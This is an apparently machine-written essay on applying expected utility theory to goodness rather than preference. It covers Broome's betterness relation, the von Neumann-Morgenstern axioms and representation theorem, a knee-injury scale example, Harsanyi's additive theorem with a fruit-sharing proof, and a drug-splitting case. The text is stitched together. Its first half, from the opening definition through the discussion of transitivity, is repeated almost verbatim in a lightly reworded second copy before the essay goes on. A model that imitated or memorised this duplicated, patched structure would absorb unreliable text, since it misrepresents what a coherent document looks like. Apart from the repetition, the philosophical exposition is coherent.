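# Expected utility theory applied to goodness instead of preference

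## What a utility function represents when it is applied to goodness

Expected utility theory is the standard mathematical account of how to rank options whose results are uncertain. It assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible result. An option ranks higher the greater its average utility, weighted by the probabilities of its possible results. The philosopher Frank Ramsey developed a version in 1926. In 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the version that became widely used. They, and nearly all the economists who followed, took the ranking to represent a person's preferences and the utilities to describe what that person wanted.

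The same mathematics can also be used in ethics. The economist John Harsanyi came close to this use in 1955, with a theorem that builds a ranking for a whole society out of its members' rankings, but he wrote about preferences. The philosopher John Broome explicitly applied the techniques of utility theory to goodness in *Weighing Goods* (1991). In the opening chapter, he says that good has different "locations", meaning that it comes to different people, at different times, and in different possible states of the world. He asks how the good at all these locations combines to make up overall good. For example, a society with a smaller total of good, evenly spread, might be better than a less equal one with a larger total. A utility function that bears on such questions can't represent anyone's preferences, so it needs another interpretation.

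### Outcomes, prospects and betterness

An *outcome* is a way things might turn out, described in enough detail to include everything that matters to its value. If it matters that somebody broke a promise along the way, the broken promise is part of the outcome. A *prospect* is a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability. An operation with a 90% chance of curing a patient and a 10% chance of leaving her as she was is a prospect. So is a certain cure, in which one outcome has probability 1. A single ranking of prospects therefore covers both certainties and gambles.

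The *betterness relation* is the relation "is at least as good as" among prospects. Prospect A is better than prospect B if A is at least as good as B and B is not at least as good as A. They are equally good if each is at least as good as the other. *Personal betterness* concerns what is better for one person, and *general betterness* concerns what is better overall, counting everyone. McCarthy, in *Probability in Ethics*, restricts the personal relation to prospects in which the person exists whatever happens, which sets aside the question of whether existing can be better for someone than never existing.

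"Better for" has a broad sense here. People say exercise is good for you even if you hate it, and in that narrow, prudential sense mere fun might not count as good for you. Broome (1999), in *Ethics out of Economics*, includes anything worth having, so if kayaking thrills you more than climbing does, kayaking may well be better for you.

Broome starts from "better" rather than "good" because he thinks ethics needs comparisons. If you know everything that is good for a thirsty person, such as water, beer, half a pint and a pint, you still don't know what to give her. He thinks Epicurus also neglected comparisons when he argued that death cannot harm you, on the grounds that all good and evil lies in sensation and the dead have none. Even if Epicurus was right about sensation, the argument fails, because a person who dies misses the good sensations she would have had by living on, and a life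 with more of them is better for her than a life with fewer.

### The four axioms, for preference and then for goodness

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem starts from four assumptions about a ranking of prospects. We first read them as assumptions about a person's preferences, where $A \succsim B$ means that she prefers A to B or is indifferent between them, and $A \succ B$ means that she prefers A to B.

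The mixture $pA + (1-p)C$ is the prospect of facing A with probability $p$ and C otherwise. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li 2025) gives an example with three outcomes, which have chances of 0.7, 0.3 and 0 under A, and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 under C. When $p = 0.6$, the first outcome has a chance of 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5 under the mixture, and the other two have chances of 0.3 and 0.2.

- *Completeness.* She can rank any two prospects: $A \succsim B$ or $B \succsim A$.
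- *Transitivity.* If $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$, then $A \succsim C$.
- *Independence.* Mixing two prospects with the same third prospect, at the same odds, never changes which of the two she prefers: for every C and every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, $A \succsim B$ if and only if $pA + (1-p)C \succsim pB + (1-p)C$.
- *Continuity.* If $A \succ B \succ C$, there are probabilities $p$ and $q$, strictly between 0 and 1, such that $pA + (1-p)C \succ B$ and $B \succ qA + (1-q)C$.

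Some presentations add a fifth condition. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, for example, includes the condition that a gamble whose prizes are further gambles ranks equally with a simple gamble that gives the same final chance of each outcome. This condition holds automatically when prospects are defined as outcomes and their probabilities.

Independence is the most important axiom, and the usual argument for it uses a biased coin. Suppose you prefer A to B and must choose between two options that depend on the toss. On heads, one gives you A and the other gives you B. On tails, both give you C. Your choice matters only if the coin lands heads, which has some chance of happening, so you should prefer the option that includes A. Continuity is easier to explain with money. Someone who prefers $1,000 to $100 and $100 to $10 satisfies it if she would give up a certain $100 for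 a near-certain $1,000 with, say, a one-in-a-billion risk of getting only $10.

Now let the same symbols $A \succsim B$ mean "A is at least as good as B". Completeness becomes the claim that, of any two prospects, one is at least as good as the other. Transitivity becomes the claim that when A is at least as good as B, it is also at least as good as every prospect that B equals or beats. Independence becomes the claim that mixing two prospects with the same third at the same odds never changes which of them is better. Continuity becomes the claim that if A is better than B and B better than C, then A with a small enough risk of C instead is better than B, and C with a small enough chance of A instead is worse than B. These are claims about general good, but adding "for her" throughout makes them claims about one person's good. A betterness relation that satisfies all four is *coherent*.

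### The representation theorem and a scale from 0 to 1

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that any relation satisfying the four axioms has a utility function $u$, which assigns a number to each outcome so that

$$A \succsim B \iff \sum_i p_i\,u(x_i) \;\ge\; \sum_i q_i\,u(x_i),$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the chances of outcome $x_i$ under A and under B. They also proved that the function is nearly unique. Another function $u'$ represents the same relation in the same way if and only if $u' = au + b$ for some constants $a$ and $b$ with $a$ positive. Li has written out both halves in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Broome's name for a number of this kind is *expectational utility*.

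A patient with a badly damaged knee has three possible outcomes. From best to worst for her, they are recovering fully, keeping a stiff knee that she can walk on, and losing the leg. Such a scale for her good can put losing the leg at 0 and recovering fully at 1. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary because $a$ and $b$ are free.

A gamble between full recovery and losing the leg is better for her than the stiff knee if recovery is nearly certain, and worse if losing the leg is nearly certain. Given the axioms, there is exactly one chance of recovery at which the gamble and the stiff knee are equally good. Suppose it is 0.7. The gamble's expected utility is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, so the stiff knee must have a utility of 0.7 too.

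A surgeon now offers an operation with a 60% chance of full recovery and a 40% chance of losing the leg. The operation has an expected utility of 0.6 and the stiff knee has a utility of 0.7, so keeping the stiff knee is better for her. The arithmetic only represents a comparison you can make without it. The stiff knee is exactly as good as a 70:30 gamble between full recovery and losing the leg, and that gamble is better than a 60:40 one.

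The scale is more useful for more complicated prospects. Suppose physiotherapy offers an even chance of full recovery or a stiff knee. By independence, you can replace the stiff knee with the gamble that is equally good, a 70% chance of full recovery and a 30% chance of losing the leg, and the prospect stays exactly as good as before. The chance of full recovery is now 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85. The prospect's expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7, which is also 0.85. The core of the proof is to replace every intermediate outcome in this way, which reduces any prospect to a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. The prospect's expected utility is the chance of the best outcome in that gamble.

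Suppose you relabel the scale with $u' = 4u + 1$. Losing the leg gets 1, the stiff knee 3.8 and full recovery 5. The operation averages 3.4, so it still ranks below the stiff knee. If you square the original numbers instead, the three outcomes keep their order, at 0, 0.49 and 1, but the operation still averages 0.6 and now ranks above the stiff knee. So changing the zero and the unit preserves the representation, but squaring doesn't. Temperature works the same way: 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so "twice as hot" is meaningless on both scales, but if one rise in temperature is twice another in Celsius, it is also twice the other in Fahrenheit. Scales like this are *cardinal*, which means that ratios of differences are meaningful on them, though the zero and the unit are arbitrary.

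The zero and unit of each person's scale are arbitrary, so a 0.7 for one patient and a 0.7 for another can't be taken to represent equal amounts of good without some further assumption.

The stiff knee's value of 0.7 came from a comparison of *prospects*, and could not have been derived from the order of the three outcomes alone. McCarthy shows this with three ordered outcomes, the best assigned 1 and the worst 0. If the middle one is assigned 0.9, an even gamble on the other two is worse than it; if it is assigned 0.1, the gamble is better. Both assignments respect the order. McCarthy is criticizing moral philosophers, including Derek Parfit and Samuel Scheffler, who rank outcomes and then suppose that expected utility theory will rank the risky prospects for them. Somebody has to make at least some judgements about risk before the theory can extend them consistently to the rest. The theorem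 leaves open whether the 0.7 also measures an amount of wellbeing, so that the patient's wellbeing with the stiff knee is seven-tenths of the way from its level in the worst outcome to its level in the best.

### Why the change of subject matters

Applying expected utility theory to goodness instead of preference does not change the mathematics. In a survey of utility theory, Fishburn observed that most such theories, without their interpretation, are abstract theories of two-place relations. Broome's proposal relies on this, because the theorems hold for any relation that satisfies the axioms.

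Preferences are a poor guide to what is good, partly because they can rest on mistakes. Broome brushed his teeth thoroughly twice a day because he thought it was good for them, until his dentist began hinting that he was wearing them out. If the dentist was right, Broome preferred what was worse for him. Economists who accept such cases usually turn to the preferences a person would have if she were well informed and thinking rationally, which Broome grants is nearer the truth. But preferences can also be monstrously selfish without any error of fact or logic. Hume held that it is not irrational to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. McCarthy accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that Hume was right about rationality, but points out that the destruction would still be neither better overall nor better for the person who preferred it.

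Many economists are uneasy about separating a person's good from her preferences, because it sounds paternalistic. Broome replies that speaking of a person's good is not in itself paternalistic. You can think that people should get what they choose and that they sometimes choose the worse thing. His approach allows for the view that preferences determine good, but it doesn't assume that view, or the view that good consists in pleasant experience, or in knowledge and friendship. He argues that ethics should adopt the form of economic theory but not its substance, the doctrine that whatever you prefer is better for you.

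Applying the axioms to goodness changes the question from whether a rational person's preferences must obey them to whether they are true of goodness. An argument that settles the first question can be useless for the second.

Completeness is the clearest example of an axiom that is harder to defend for goodness than for preference. Some economists define a person's preferences as what she would choose, which guarantees completeness because she will always choose something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) questions whether preferences are complete by comparing two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. The doubt is stronger for goodness, because choosing one of these outcomes could not make it better than the other.

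The arguments for transitivity differ between preferences and betterness. The traditional defence for preferences is the money pump. Someone with circular preferences will trade A for B, B for C, and then pay a little to get back to A, ending up poorer. That gives her a reason to make her preferences transitive, but no reason to think that *betterness* is transitive. For that, Broome (1999), in *Goodness is reducible to betterness*, appeals to logic, arguing that "Fer than" is transitive for any property F, as "taller than" is. Larry Temkin disagrees, because different factors might matter in different comparisons. If speed matters between the first car and the second, safety between the second and the third, and beauty between the first and the third, the comparisons can form a circle. Broome would answer that the goodness of a fully described thing cannot depend on what you compare it with.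 That seems right to me as an account of how "better" ordinarily works, but Temkin denies it, so the appeal to logic will not persuade him.

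## What a utility function represents when it is applied to goodness

Expected utility theory is the standard mathematical account of how to rank options whose results are uncertain. It assigns each possible result a number, called its utility. An option's score is the average of the utilities of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities, and options with higher scores rank higher. Frank Ramsey wrote a version of the theory in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the version that caught on in 1944. They and nearly all later economists took the ranking to represent someone's preferences, so the utilities described what that person wanted.

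The same mathematics can also be used in ethics. The economist John Harsanyi came close to this in 1955 with a theorem that builds a ranking for a whole society out of its members' rankings, but he wrote about preferences. The philosopher John Broome explicitly applied the techniques of utility theory to goodness in *Weighing Goods* (1991). He writes in the opening chapter that good has different "locations", meaning that it comes to different people, at different times, and in different possible states of the world. He asks how the good at all these locations combines to make up overall good. For example, a society with a smaller total of good, evenly spread, might be better than a less equal one with a larger total. A utility function used to answer such questions can't represent anyone's preferences, so it needs another interpretation.

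### Outcomes, prospects and betterness

An *outcome* is a way things might turn out, described in enough detail to include everything that matters to its value. If it matters that somebody broke a promise along the way, the broken promise is part of the outcome. A *prospect* is a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability. An operation with a 90% chance of curing a patient and a 10% chance of leaving her as she was is a prospect. So is a certain cure, where one outcome has probability 1. A single ranking of prospects therefore covers both certain outcomes and gambles.

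The *betterness relation* is the relation "is at least as good as" among prospects. Prospect A is better than prospect B if A is at least as good as B but B is not at least as good as A, and they are equally good if each is at least as good as the other. *Personal betterness* concerns what is better for one person, and *general betterness* concerns what is better overall, counting everyone. In *Probability in Ethics*, McCarthy restricts the personal relation to prospects in which the person exists whatever happens, which sets aside the question of whether existing can be better for someone than never existing.

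"Better for" has a broad sense here. People say that exercise is good for you even if you hate it, and in that narrow, prudential sense fun might not count. Broome (1999), in *Ethics out of Economics*, counts anything worth having as good for you, so if kayaking thrills you more than climbing does, kayaking may well be better for you.

Broome starts from "better" rather than "good" because he thinks ethics needs comparisons. You could know everything that is good for a thirsty person, including water, beer, half a pint and a pint, and still not know what to give her. He thinks Epicurus also neglected comparisons when he argued that death cannot harm you because all good and evil lies in sensation and the dead have none. Even if Epicurus was right about sensation, his argument fails once you compare dying with living on. Someone who dies misses the sensations she would have had, and if the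 good ones would have outweighed the bad, living on would have been better for her.

### The four axioms, for preference and then for goodness

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem starts from four assumptions about a ranking of prospects. We can first read them as assumptions about a person's preferences. $A \succsim B$ means that she prefers A to B or is indifferent between them, and $A \succ B$ means that she prefers A to B.

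The mixture $pA + (1-p)C$ is the prospect of facing A with probability $p$ and C otherwise. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li 2025) gives an example with three outcomes, to which A assigns chances of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and C assigns chances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If $p = 0.6$, the first outcome has a chance of 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5 in the mixture, and the other two have chances of 0.3 and 0.2.

- *Completeness.* She can rank any two prospects: $A \succsim B$ or $B \succsim A$.
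- *Transitivity.* If $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$, then $A \succsim C$.
- *Independence.* Mixing two prospects with the same third prospect, at the same odds, never changes which of the two she prefers: for every C and every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, $A \succsim B$ if and only if $pA + (1-p)C \succsim pB + (1-p)C$.
- *Continuity.* If $A \succ B \succ C$, there are probabilities $p$ and $q$, strictly between 0 and 1, such that $pA + (1-p)C \succ B$ and $B \succ qA + (1-q)C$.

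Some presentations add a fifth condition. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* includes the condition that a gamble whose prizes are further gambles ranks equally with a simple gamble that has the same final chances. This holds automatically if a prospect is just a set of outcomes with probabilities.

Expected utility theory relies most on the Independence axiom, which is usually defended with the example of a biased coin. Two gambles both give you C on tails, but on heads one gives you A and the other gives you B. Your choice makes no difference on tails, and heads has some chance of coming up, so if you prefer A to B, you should prefer the gamble with A. Continuity is easier to understand with money. Someone who prefers $1,000 to $100, and $100 to $10, satisfies it if she would give up a certain $100 for a near-certain $1,000 with, say, a one-in-a-billion risk of getting only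 $10.

Now let $A \succsim B$ mean "A is at least as good as B". The axioms keep the same symbols, but completeness is now the claim that, of any two prospects, one is at least as good as the other. Transitivity is the claim that when A is at least as good as B, it is also at least as good as every prospect that B equals or beats. Under independence, mixing two prospects with the same third at the same odds never changes which of them is better. Under continuity, if A is better than B and B better than C, then a gamble between A and C is better than B when the chance of C is small enough, and worse than B when the chance of A is small enough. These claims concern general good, but adding "for her" throughout makes them claims about one person's good. A betterness relation that satisfies all four axioms is *coherent*.

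### The representation theorem and a scale from 0 to 1

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that any relation satisfying the four axioms has a utility function $u$, which assigns a number to each outcome so that

$$A \succsim B \iff \sum_i p_i\,u(x_i) \;\ge\; \sum_i q_i\,u(x_i),$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the chances of outcome $x_i$ under A and under B. They also proved that the function is nearly unique. Another function $u'$ represents the same relation in the same way if and only if $u' = au + b$ for some constants $a$ and $b$ with $a$ positive. Li has written out both halves in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Broome's name for a number of this kind is *expectational utility*.

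We can build such a scale for the good of a patient with a badly damaged knee. She has three possible outcomes, listed from best to worst for her: she recovers fully, she keeps a stiff knee that she can walk on, or she loses the leg. We assign 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. These two numbers are arbitrary, since $a$ and $b$ are free.

Next, we can compare the stiff knee with gambles between full recovery and losing the leg. The gamble is better for her than the stiff knee if recovery is nearly certain, and worse if losing the leg is nearly certain. The axioms imply that the two are equally good at exactly one chance of recovery. If that chance is 0.7, the gamble's expected utility is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, so the stiff knee must also have a utility of 0.7.

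A surgeon now offers the patient an operation with a 60% chance of full recovery and a 40% chance of losing the leg. Its expected utility is 0.6, and the stiff knee has a utility of 0.7, so it is better for her to keep the stiff knee. The arithmetic only represents comparisons you can make without it. The stiff knee is exactly as good for her as a 70% chance of full recovery and a 30% chance of losing the leg, and that gamble is better than a 60:40 gamble on the same two outcomes.

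The scale is useful for evaluating more complicated prospects. Suppose physiotherapy offers an even chance of full recovery or a stiff knee. By independence, replacing the stiff knee with the equally good 70:30 gamble between full recovery and loss of the leg leaves the prospect exactly as good as before. The chance of recovery is now 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85, and otherwise the leg is lost. The prospect's expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7, which is also 0.85. The main step of the proof is to replace every intermediate outcome with its equivalent gamble, which reduces any prospect to some chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst. On this scale, a prospect's expected utility is that chance of the best outcome.

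If we rescale the utilities with $u' = 4u + 1$, losing the leg gets 1, the stiff knee 3.8 and full recovery 5. The operation averages 3.4, so it still ranks below the stiff knee. If we square the original utilities instead, the three outcomes keep their order, at 0, 0.49 and 1, but the operation still averages 0.6 and now ranks above the stiff knee. So changing the zero and the unit preserves the representation, but squaring destroys it. The same is true of temperature scales. 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so "twice as hot" has no meaning on either scale, but one rise in temperature can be twice another on both. A scale is *cardinal* if its zero and unit are arbitrary but ratios of differences on it are meaningful.

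Each patient's scale has its own arbitrary zero and unit, so without some further assumption, a 0.7 for one patient does not represent the same amount of good as a 0.7 for another.

The 0.7 came from a comparison of *prospects* and could not have been derived from the order of the three outcomes alone. McCarthy illustrates this with three ordered outcomes, the best at 1 and the worst at 0. If the middle one is at 0.9, an even gamble on the other two is worse than it; if it is at 0.1, the gamble is better. Both choices respect the order. McCarthy is criticizing moral philosophers, including Derek Parfit and Samuel Scheffler, who rank outcomes and then suppose that expected utility theory will rank the risky prospects for them. Somebody has to make at least some judgements about risk first, and the axioms then determine what is consistent with them. The theorem leaves open whether the 0.7 also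 measures an amount of wellbeing.

### Why the change of subject matters

Applying expected utility theory to goodness instead of preference does not change the mathematics. Fishburn observed in a survey of utility theory that most such theories, stripped of interpretation, are abstract theories of two-place relations. Every theorem therefore holds for any relation that satisfies the axioms, and Broome's proposal relies on this.

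Preferences are a poor guide to what is good, which is why the theory is applied to goodness instead. They can rest on mistakes. For example, Broome brushed his teeth thoroughly twice a day because he thought it good for them, until his dentist began hinting that he was wearing them out. If the dentist was right, Broome had preferred what was worse for him. Economists who take such cases seriously usually turn to the preferences a person would have if she were well informed and thinking rationally. Broome grants that this is nearer the truth. But preferences can also be extremely selfish without any error of fact or logic. Hume held that it is not irrational to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. McCarthy points out that even if Hume was right about rationality, the destruction would be neither better overall nor better for the person who preferred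 it.

Many economists are uneasy about separating a person's good from her preferences, because it sounds paternalistic. Broome replies that speaking of a person's good is not in itself paternalistic, because you can think that people should get what they choose and that they sometimes choose the worse thing. His approach allows for the view that preferences determine good but doesn't assume it. It also doesn't assume that good consists in pleasant experience, or in knowledge and friendship. He argues that ethics should adopt the form of economic theory but not its substance, the doctrine that whatever you prefer is better for you.

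When the axioms are applied to goodness instead of preference, the question is whether they are true, not whether a rational person must obey them. An argument that settles whether a rational person must obey them can be useless for deciding whether they are true of goodness.

Completeness is the clearest case. Some economists define a person's preferences as what she would choose, which makes them complete because she will always choose something. No similar argument works for goodness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) raises a doubt about whether preferences are complete, using the question of whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more to reach the age of sixty. The doubt is stronger for goodness, since choosing one of these outcomes could not make it better.

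The arguments for transitivity differ between preference and betterness. The traditional defence for preferences is the money pump, in which someone with circular preferences trades A for B and B for C, then pays a little to get back to A, ending where she started but poorer. This gives a trader a reason to make her preferences transitive, but it is no reason to think that *betterness* is transitive. Broome (1999), in *Goodness is reducible to betterness*, appeals instead to logic: whatever property F is, "Fer than" is transitive, just as "taller than" is. Larry Temkin disagrees, because different considerations may matter in different comparisons. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's illustration, speed matters between the first car and the second, safety between the second and the third, and beauty between the first and the third, so the comparisons can form a circle. Broome would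 answer that the goodness of a fully described thing cannot depend on what it is compared with. That fits the ordinary use of "better", but Temkin denies it, so the appeal to logic is unlikely to persuade him.

Independence changes least when the theory is applied to goodness instead of preference. McCarthy notes that the coin argument applies directly to betterness, with no mention of rationality: on tails the two mixtures lead to the same thing, and on heads one of them leads to something better. But the argument assumes that all the good in a prospect lies in the branches it might lead to. Someone who thinks a fair chance, or safety from risk, has value of its own will find that value in the prospect as a whole, and can ask why it doesn't count.

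In chapter 6, "The Coherence of Good", Broome (1991) set out to show that personal and general betterness both satisfy the four axioms. The straightforward way would have been to show that rational preferences are coherent and then match each betterness relation with somebody's rational preferences, but he concluded that this could not completely succeed. By 1999 he was more guarded, writing that both relations satisfy the axioms "fairly well, though not perfectly", and probably better than people's actual preferences do. A relation that breaks any of the axioms has no exact expectational utility function, so anyone who relies on one needs to say where the misfit lies and why it does no damage.

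### The two meanings of "utility"

In plain English "utility" means usefulness. Broome (1991), in *Utility*, traces how Jeremy Bentham narrowed the word to one kind of usefulness, the tendency to produce benefit, pleasure, good or happiness. Economists have since used it in two senses. When they judge policies, they often write the value of a state of society as a function of everyone's utilities, and by a person's utility they mean her wellbeing. When they explain behaviour, they mean the value of a function that represents her preferences, so one thing has more utility for her than another if and only if she prefers it.

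Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, complains that using "utility" in both senses has done damage, first in economics and more recently in philosophy. If utility is defined as what represents a person's preferences, it is true by definition that people's preferences maximise their utility. If utility means a person's good, the same sentence means that people always prefer what is best for them, a bold claim that the example of the teeth is enough to refute. An economist who uses one word for both can move from the definition to the bold claim without noticing. With expected utility theory, they can also slip from "this function represents her preferences among prospects" to "this function measures how well off she is".

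Expected utility theory applied to goodness makes no use of preferences, so the gap between what a person prefers and what is better for her does not arise. It is still a mistake to say that one prospect is better than another because its expected utility is higher. The utility function only represents the ranking of prospects, and its numbers are derived from that ranking. Broome thinks everyone should stop using "utility" to mean a person's good, since English already has "good", "wellbeing" and "benefit".

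## The additive view: general good as a sum of personal good

If five people exist, there are six betterness relations, one for each person and one for general betterness. If all six are coherent, each has its own expectational utility function, but coherence alone doesn't connect the six functions. The oldest proposal about how they are connected is that general good is the sum of personal good. Jeremy Bentham told his readers to add up the good and bad tendencies of an act for everyone it affects and "take the balance". Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Bentham gave no reason for adding them instead of combining them in some other way. Mill and Sidgwick argued for other parts of utilitarianism but took the adding for granted.

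The *additive view*, which John Harsanyi and Broome share, is that general good is the sum of personal good. Harsanyi argued for it in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), assuming that a person's good consists in getting what she prefers. *Utilitarianism and expected utility* (Broome 1987) reinterprets his theorem so that it does not need this assumption.

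### The theorem stated for betterness

Take a fixed, finite group of people, all of whom exist whatever happens. Broome states the theorem with three premises.

- *Personal coherence.* Each person's betterness relation satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
- *General coherence.* The general betterness relation satisfies them too.
- *The principle of personal good.* If one prospect is better than another for someone and at least as good for everyone, it is better overall. If two prospects are equally good for each person, they are equally good overall.

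Given these premises, general betterness has an expectational utility function $U$ that is the sum of expectational utility functions for the individual people:

$$U(A) = u_1(A) + u_2(A) + \dots + u_n(A).$$

Here $A$ can be any prospect, and $u_1(A)$ is the first person's expected utility under it. One prospect is better overall than another if and only if its total is higher.

The formula holds for *some* choice of personal utility functions, but Greaves stresses that an arbitrary choice will generally fail. If you multiply one patient's utilities by four and leave everyone else's alone, she counts for four times as much in the total. So an unweighted sum needs suitably chosen personal scales, and whether the numbers on them are amounts of wellbeing is a further question. The theorem also requires a fixed group, because it compares how well the same people fare under different prospects.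 *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2017) proves one theorem for constant populations and extends it to changing ones.

The principle of personal good is the ex ante Pareto principle from economics, with "better for" in place of "prefers". Harsanyi's 1955 proof used only the half about equally good prospects, which allows a person's good to count negatively. For example, a moral view that ranks prospects by Ann's good minus Bob's satisfies this half, because it ranks two prospects equally whenever they are equally good for Ann and equally good for Bob. But it violates the other half, because it counts a gain to Bob as a loss. The full principle guarantees that everyone's good counts positively.

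### Why the total has to be a sum

Broome remarked that the additive structure "arises from the mathematics, in a not very intuitive fashion". In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) try to make it intuitive with a proof about sharing out fruit.

Suppose a banana is the best fruit for both Ann and Bob, and a coconut is the worst. On each one's personal scale, a banana is at 1 and a coconut is at 0. An apple is at 0.6 for Ann, which means it is as good for her as a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut. A strawberry is at 0.8 for Bob. On the general scale, a banana each is at 1 and a coconut each is at 0. The problem is to find the general utility, $x$, of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

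Compare two ways of using a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Together | Ann gets an apple, Bob a strawberry | Both get coconuts |
| Separately | Ann gets an apple, Bob a coconut | Ann gets a coconut, Bob a strawberry |

Each row gives Ann an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. The two rows are equally good for each of them, so by the principle of personal good they are equally good overall. By general coherence, the general utility of the top row is half of $x$, because two coconuts have a utility of 0. The general utility of the bottom row is half that of "apple for Ann, coconut for Bob" plus half that of "coconut for Ann, strawberry for Bob". Since the rows have equal utility, doubling both shows that $x$ is the sum of those last two utilities, which is where the plus sign in Harsanyi's formula comes from.

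We still need to find the two utilities. Suppose that giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut has a general utility of 0.4. An apple is as good for Ann as a 60% chance of a banana, and Bob gets a coconut either way, so "apple for Ann, coconut for Bob" has a general utility of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. By the same coin argument, with bananas in place of the apple and the strawberry, the general utilities of giving only Ann a banana and giving only Bob a banana must add up to 1, so the second is 0.6. "Coconut for Ann, strawberry for Bob" then has a general utility of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and $x$ is 0.24 + 0.48 = 0.72.

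The 0.4 and 0.6 are weights on Ann's and Bob's utilities. They come from a judgement about general betterness, namely how good it is for Ann alone to have the best fruit. The theorem doesn't supply that judgement, but it does show that the weights stay the same whatever fruit Ann and Bob get. If Ann's scale runs from 0 to 0.4 instead of from 0 to 1, and Bob's from 0 to 0.6, general utility is the unweighted sum of their utilities.

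d'Aspremont and Mongin, in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, prove the result for any number of people. The argument has the same ingredients.

1. If two prospects give every person the same expected utility, they are equally good for each person, so they are equally good overall. General utility therefore depends only on the list of personal utilities. We can write $U(A) = F(a)$, where $a$ is the list $(u_1(A), \dots, u_n(A))$.
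2. Every utility function here is expectational. So if you mix A and B with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, each person's utility is the same mixture of her utilities under A and B, and general utility is the same mixture of the two general utilities. This means that $F(pa + (1-p)b) = pF(a) + (1-p)F(b)$.
3. A function that respects every mixture in this way has a flat graph, with no curves or bends. It must have the form $F(a) = w_1a_1 + \dots + w_na_n + c$, where the weights and $c$ are constants.
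4. Each weight is positive, because a prospect that is better for one person and equally good for the rest must have a higher general utility. Multiplying each person's scale by her weight, and dropping the constant, leaves a plain sum.

The proof also needs a large enough supply of prospects. In the fruit example, it had to be possible for Ann to get an apple while Bob got a coconut. Harsanyi relied on an assumption of this kind but didn't state it until 1992, although Resnik had pointed it out in 1983. If Ann's and Bob's utilities always rose and fell together, general betterness would still have an additive representation, but the weights would be arbitrary. Counting Ann double and Bob once would give the same ranking as counting them equally. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk consider the assumption harmless, since we can consider merely possible cases in ethics. That seems right, because a theory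 of what makes outcomes better ought to cover cases that never arise.

### Two patients and a coin

The premises look mild, but they have a result that many people reject. Suppose two patients need a drug and there is only one dose. A patient who gets the whole dose has a utility of 10, one who gets none has 0, and if they split it, each has 4. The possible outcomes, with the first patient's utility listed first, are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). Many people would say that splitting the dose is best, even though the total utility is 8 instead of 10.

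If a coin toss decides which patient gets the whole dose, each has an even chance of 10 or 0, and so an expected utility of 5. This is better for both patients than the certain 4 each would get from splitting the dose, so by the principle of personal good, the coin toss is better overall.

Suppose it is equally good whichever patient gets the whole dose. By general coherence, a toss between two equally good outcomes is as good as either one, so (10, 0) is as good as the toss. Since the toss is better than (4, 4), giving the whole dose to the first patient without a toss is also better than splitting it. The same is true of giving it to the second patient.

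Denying that the two unequal outcomes are equally good does little to avoid this conclusion. If (10, 0) is better than (0, 10), a toss between them can't be better than (10, 0), so (10, 0) is still better than (4, 4). The only difference is that (0, 10) might now be worse than splitting the dose.

Because the numbers are expectational utilities, the conclusion is less strange than it would be if they were doses or years of life. A utility of 4 for half the dose means that half the dose is as good for a patient as a 40% chance of the whole dose. If running a risk is bad for her, the 4 already reflects that. Each patient, considering only her own good, should therefore choose the coin toss over half the dose. Anyone who prefers to split the dose has to reject what is better for both patients, or else say that the toss is better than either of its possible outcomes.

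The ranking also cannot depend on who is ahead. d'Aspremont and Mongin show that, when we rank lists of personal utilities, the independence axiom is equivalent to requiring that the ranking stay the same if we add a different constant to each person's utilities or multiply everyone's by the same positive number. If we add 100 to the first patient's utilities, the choice between (10, 0) and (4, 4) becomes a choice between (110, 0) and (104, 4). The first patient is now far ahead in both cases, but the ranking must be the same as before. It can depend only on how the first patient's extra 6 compares with the second patient's extra 4.

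Harsanyi had reached the additive view by another route in 1953, with his impartial observer argument. In Broome's account in *Modern utilitarianism*, a person has to choose which of several equally populous societies to live in, knowing that she has an equal chance of being anyone in the one she chooses. If she takes on the tastes and circumstances of the person she becomes, her expected utility in a society is the average of its members' utilities. According to expected utility theory, she should choose the society with the highest average, which also has the highest total because the populations are equal. Harsanyi inferred that this society is the best one. In the drug case, she would choose (10, 0), where her expected utility is 5, over (4, 4). John Rawls later used a similar device, the "veil of ignorance", but thought that the person behind it should choose the society whose worst-off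 member is best off, which favours (4, 4). Even if Harsanyi was right about her choice, his argument also needs the premise that the best society is the one a self-interested person would choose without knowing her place in it. The 1955 theorem doesn't depend on that premise, so it is the stronger argument.

### The case for the premises

Anyone who finds the result about the drug unacceptable has to reject a premise, so the additive view is only as well supported as its premises.

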